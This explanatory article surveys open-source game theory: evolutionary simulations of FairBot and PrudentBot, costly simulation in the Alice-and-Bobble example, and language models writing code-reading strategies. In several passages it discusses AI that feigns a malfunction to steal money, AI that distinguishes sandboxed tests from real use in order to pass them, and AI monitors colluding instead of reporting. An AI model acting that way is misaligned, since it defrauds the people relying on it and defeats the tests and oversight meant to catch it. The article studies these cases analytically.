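Duclaux and colleagues simulated replicator dynamics in a game where examining the opponent doesn't affect a program's payoff. They used eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, a FairBot with a limit on proof length and its mirror image, but not PrudentBot. They proved in Lean how the programs play against each other, except for two pairings that depend on an open question about the length of proofs. Each program got 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. When one program defected against a cooperator, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got −1.

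All 1,000 random starting populations reached full cooperation. Under the other possible answer to the open question, 959 did, and the remaining 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended. Adding two "troll" programs lowered the share from 100 to 97.5 per cent. One of the trolls defects only against FairBot, so it cooperates with DefectBot, which gives DefectBot an advantage over FairBot.

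In the main simulation, none of the 1,000 populations kept cycling. In 955 of them, CooperateBot and FairBot ended up coexisting with a third program, TitForTatBot. All three cooperate with each other and get a payoff of 2, so none has an advantage and their shares stop changing. FairBot survived in every population, with a final share of at least 15 per cent.

In a finite population, these shares would drift at random. With the payoffs that Duclaux and colleagues used, a DefectBot earns three times the CooperateBots' share of the population, so DefectBots start to spread if that share exceeds two-thirds. Without a modeling penalty, CooperateBots would reach two-thirds only by chance. A penalty on the other two programs would give CooperateBots a steady advantage over them, as in the first step of Garrabrant's cycle.

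## Paying to simulate, and what it means for AI agents

Ten years before Garrabrant's post, *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) described a model in which a program's payoff shrinks the longer it runs. A program that runs for t steps keeps a fraction δᵗ of its payoff, where δ is slightly less than 1, and a program that never halts gets nothing. Fortnow suggests 1 − 10⁻¹² as a realistic value of δ. With that value, a program that runs for a trillion steps loses about 63 per cent of its payoff.

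Fortnow's main theorem covers two-player games with no negative payoffs in which each player can get more than the lowest payoff the other can hold them to. For any pattern of play that gives each player at least that minimum on average, the programs have an equilibrium with payoffs as close to the pattern's as desired, provided δ is close enough to 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is one such pattern.

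Fortnow's equilibrium holds because its programs resemble CliqueBot. Each compares the opponent's text with the expected text and plays the agreed move if they match. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and chooses the most damaging reply. A CooperateBot would save the time spent comparing texts, but its own text would not match and it would get 0. Fortnow's programs therefore avoid the free-riding that undermines FairBot, but an extra space in a program's text can still make them punish each other.

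### Alice and Bobble

In Fortnow's and Garrabrant's games, both players can examine each other. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies a game in which only one player can simulate the other, and must pay a cost c to do so.

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers an AI assistant to manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split equally. But Bobble may have instructed the AI to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. In every equilibrium of this game, the AI would defect too often for the offer to be worthwhile, so Alice walks away.

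Bobble then shares some of the AI's source code. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and learn what it will do. The AI cannot detect whether it is in the sandbox. The table gives the payoffs to Alice and Bobble, in thousands of dollars, compared with walking away.

| Alice's choice | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Walk away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
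| Trust without looking | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Simulate, then trust only a cooperative AI | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

The option to simulate creates a new equilibrium, in which both sides choose at random.

1. Suppose the AI defects with probability d. Alice gets 25 − 125d on average by trusting and 18 − 25d by simulating. These are equal when d is 7 per cent, and both are then 16.25.
2. Bobble gets 25 if the AI cooperates. If the AI defects, Bobble gets 150 when Alice trusts blindly and nothing when Alice simulates. The two options are equal when Alice trusts blindly one time in six and simulates the other five.

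Alice therefore gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. The AI steals the money in about 1.2 per cent of games, when it defects and Alice does not look.

The old outcome remains an equilibrium. If the AI defects at least 72 per cent of the time, Alice does best to walk away without paying for a simulation. Two DefectBots are also still in equilibrium in Garrabrant's game.

If the programmer charged only $1,000, Bobble would defect 1 per cent of the time and Alice's gain would rise to $23,750. Alice would still simulate five times in six, because her rate of simulation has to keep Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and Bobble doesn't pay the fee. Bobble's rate of defection falls when the fee does, because it has to keep Alice indifferent between simulating and trusting. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, in general, the simulator's strategy stays the same as the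 cost c changes, while the other player's changes linearly, except at a finite number of costs where the equilibrium changes abruptly.

Alice could simulate less often if Bobble had less to gain from theft. If a successful theft were worth $50,000 to Bobble instead of $150,000, simulating half the time would be enough. The equilibrium disappears once the fee exceeds $20,000, because Alice would then do better to walk away.

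### When simulation helps and when it hurts

Cheap simulation helps both players whenever trust is the only obstacle to cooperation. Kovařík and colleagues define such a game by imagining that the player who can be simulated publicly commits to a move first, and the other then chooses the best reply. If this would leave both better off than any equilibrium of the original game, trust is the only obstacle. Their theorem says that, for any low enough c, simulation then creates an equilibrium that both players prefer to all the original ones. (It assumes that when the simulator has several equally good replies, the other player gets the same payoff from each.)

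The prisoner's dilemma does not meet this condition. Alice wants to cooperate once she knows that the AI will, but a player in the prisoner's dilemma who learns that the opponent will cooperate does best to defect. The simulation game assumes that the simulator always makes the best reply, so paying to simulate cannot produce cooperation there. FairBot can cooperate because its code commits it to returning cooperation, even though defecting would earn it a higher payoff.

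Simulation can also harm both players. In another example, two people can start a business that earns each of them 100. The second partner then protects their share with a four-letter password. If the first partner guesses the password and steals the money, the thief gets 200 and the victim gets −10. If the guess is wrong, the first partner goes to jail and gets −999. With 456,976 possible passwords, a guess is almost certain to fail, so the partnership works.

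Simulation reveals the password, even if the second partner chose it at random, because a simulation in this model predicts the exact choice. If simulating costs less than the extra 100 from theft, the first partner will simulate and steal. The second partner expects this and refuses to start the business, so both end up worse off.

Even a player who can simulate for free may end up worse off. Kovařík and colleagues describe a game whose only equilibrium without simulation gives the simulator 2 and the other player 1. Free simulation adds an equilibrium where the simulator gets 1 and the other player gets 2, because the other player can now choose a different move and rely on the simulator to adapt to it. They also prove that determining whether simulation can help both players is, in general, computationally hard.

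### Why some cheating remains

In both Garrabrant's mixture and the Alice and Bobble equilibrium, the rate of cheating or free-riding is the cost of checking divided by the gain from catching someone. Alice saves $100,000 each time she catches the AI defecting, so if simulation costs c thousand dollars, the AI must defect with probability c/100 for simulation to be worth its cost. PrudentBot's penalty is ε higher than FairBot's, and it gains 1 each time it meets a CooperateBot, so CooperateBots must make up a share ε of the mixture. If cheating or free-riding were any rarer, nobody would pay to check, and cheating would become profitable again.

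PrudentBot's share is ε/2, so it shrinks with the modeling penalty, but Alice simulates five times in six even when the programmer's fee is small. A CooperateBot saves only the modeling penalty by free-riding, so when the penalty is small, an occasional PrudentBot is enough to deter it. Bobble would gain an extra $125,000 from theft however small the fee, so Alice still has to check often.

The remaining cheating is also more serious in the simulation game, where Bobble's AI sometimes steals Alice's savings, while CooperateBots only leave the checking to others.

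### Can real programs catch free-riders?

Garrabrant's mixture requires a program that exploits CooperateBot without losing FairBot's cooperation. Oesterheld explained to Filan why this is difficult for programs that simulate each other. The program must determine whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. In a repeated game it could defect once and observe the response, but a one-shot game doesn't allow this. It could simulate the opponent against an altered version of itself, but the opponent would then be reading a different program.

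PrudentBot avoids this by checking how the opponent acts toward DefectBot. Oesterheld finds such checks "hacky", and a simple version that uses simulation sometimes defects against its own copies. This version cooperates outright with a small probability q, as grounded FairBot does. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent against DefectBot and defects if the opponent cooperates. If the opponent defects, the program simulates the opponent against the program itself and plays the opponent's move. This program nearly always exploits CooperateBot. But its copy also cooperates with DefectBot with probability q, and when that happens in the simulation, the program defects against the copy as it would against CooperateBot.

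At each stage of the simulation, one coin flip can end the chain in cooperation, and a second is almost as likely to end it in defection. Against its copy, the program therefore cooperates with probability 1/(2 − q), which is barely more than half. Running the DefectBot test three times and taking the majority result would raise that probability to about 97 per cent when q is 1 per cent, but would require more computation.

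An opponent can also recognise the test. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, an online post, describes a program that simulates its opponent against CooperateBot and cooperates if the opponent does. The opponent can recognise CooperateBot, cooperate in the test, and then defect in the real game. The post concludes that an opponent can spot any test that uses a naive program, and that patching one such trick won't solve the problem.

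PrudentBot has the same weakness if programs can compare text. A program could defect only against the exact text of DefectBot and cooperate with everyone else. It would pass PrudentBot's test and get 2 from every program in Garrabrant's mixture. If the penalty for comparing two short texts were less than ε, this program would beat the whole mixture. A DefectBot with an extra space in its code could then exploit the program. Garrabrant's game rules this out only because modal agents can't compare text.

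The post's second idea is to replace each simulation of the real match in the opponent's code with the answer "cooperate", then check whether the edited program can still defect. This works on grounded FairBot, but two programs that use the method defect against each other, because neither contains a simulation to replace and so neither can predict the other's move. A program that simulates its opponent for one second and defects if it runs out of time also passes this check. Its edited version finishes at once, but the real one may time out and defect against the program that checked it.

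Programs that search for proofs have a different problem. PrudentBot's proof that FairBot's search fails may be longer than the limit on that search. Duclaux and colleagues show why with a program called AntiBot, which searches for a proof of length at most k that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

1. If AntiBot found the proof, it would cooperate, and the proof would be of something false. A sound system has no such proofs, so the search fails and AntiBot defects.
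2. Suppose that whenever a search with limit k failed, a proof of that failure would also fit within k. Such a proof would show that AntiBot defects.
3. AntiBot's search would then find that proof and succeed, which contradicts step 1.

Some failed searches therefore have no proof of failure within the same limit. Whether this affects the searches that PrudentBot needs to check depends on how long a proof must be to show that a system has no contradiction of length n or less. Logicians know that the proof must be at least as long as some fixed positive power of n, but they don't know whether a length of about n is enough. The original PrudentBot could use the stronger system PA+1, but Duclaux and colleagues point out that the only option for a program with a limited budget is to use a bigger one.

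The role of CooperateBot is easier to fill. Oesterheld guessed that perhaps 30 per cent of entries in a programming tournament would fundamentally not work, and said that entrants should mostly try to exploit those entries. Badly written programs could therefore give a PrudentBot something to exploit even if nobody chose to free-ride.

### Language models that write the programs

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether large language models can read and write programs for these games. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84 per cent when every name in the code was scrambled. This task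 is easier than FairBot's, because an opponent that always cooperates does not read the strategy's code in return.

In the second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs that could read the opponent's current code while playing. Each match had ten rounds. After each match, the copies saw the opponent's code and the results, then wrote new programs. Some copies had instructions to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive and purely score-maximising copies exploited the cooperative ones only moderately.

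The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they also became simpler and relied more on the history of play, often using variants of tit for tat. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not charge for reading code, so a charge does not explain these changes. The programs could instead respond to past moves, which don't exist in Garrabrant's one-shot game.

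Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used average scores from matches between the three types to model how a population would evolve. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative models and a population of deceptive models were both stable. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's, the purely score-maximising models always took over.

In a separate test, pairs of DeepSeek-V3 models were told to write programs that cooperate with similar code. The models worked independently, and their programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of moves. The models did not have to agree on an exact text, which CliqueBots require, but their programs could also use the history of play. The instructions asked for "reasonably efficient" analysis of the opponent's code, but slower programs lost no points.

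More recent models can also help with proofs about programs. Duclaux and colleagues report that agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models wrote most of their 159,000 lines of Lean over about two months. This work took considerable resources, but it suggests that AI agents could act as proof-based programs, at least when their opponents are short and simple.

### How well the games fit deployed AI

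Garrabrant called the 2018 result only a little related to AI safety and worried that readers would overestimate its relevance. Garrabrant wrote that it might matter more if a world with several powerful AIs seemed more likely, and found it useful for thinking about civilisations and how they collapse.

Oesterheld makes a stronger case for program games in general. He told Filan that they could be quite a literal model of how organisations interact through AI systems. A charity, for example, could publish the code of the system that decides how much it donates to other charities, and those charities could respond to it. But trading firms, which already use programs that compete with each other, keep their code secret because one firm's gain is usually another's loss. In an auction, the seller may publish the rules of its algorithm while the bidders reveal nothing. This is closer to the one-sided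 simulation game.

Duclaux and colleagues are interested in cooperation that people would want to prevent. Some safety methods rely on AI systems to check each other's work and report problems. If the systems collude instead, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is the bad outcome. In Garrabrant's game, a small modeling penalty would do little to stop that cooperation.

Real systems may also have only partial information about each other. In experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, each program received a list of possible opponents with probabilities, and cooperated if the combined probability of those it would cooperate with was high enough. When the required probability was 80 per cent, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared only once the information removed 48 per cent of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. When it was 50 per cent, removing 14 per cent of the uncertainty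 was enough. The programs did not have to pay for this information.

Kovařík and colleagues warn that simulation can also fail if the other party supplies fake code or changes the code after sharing it. The other party must also be willing to reveal the code, which may contain trade secrets. And the AI must be unable to tell a simulation from reality, which may become harder to ensure as AI systems become more capable. Duclaux and colleagues make the same point about safety tests, where a system that can distinguish test inputs from real ones can behave well in the tests and badly elsewhere.

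With Alice and Bobble's payoffs, the cooperative equilibrium disappears if the AI can recognise more than one in six simulations. Suppose it recognises a simulation with probability r, and then cooperates so that Alice will trust it. Even if Alice always simulates, an AI that plans to steal earns Bobble 150r on average, compared with 25 for honest cooperation, so theft earns more when r is above 1/6. The programmer's fee does not affect this limit, so cheaper simulation would not help.
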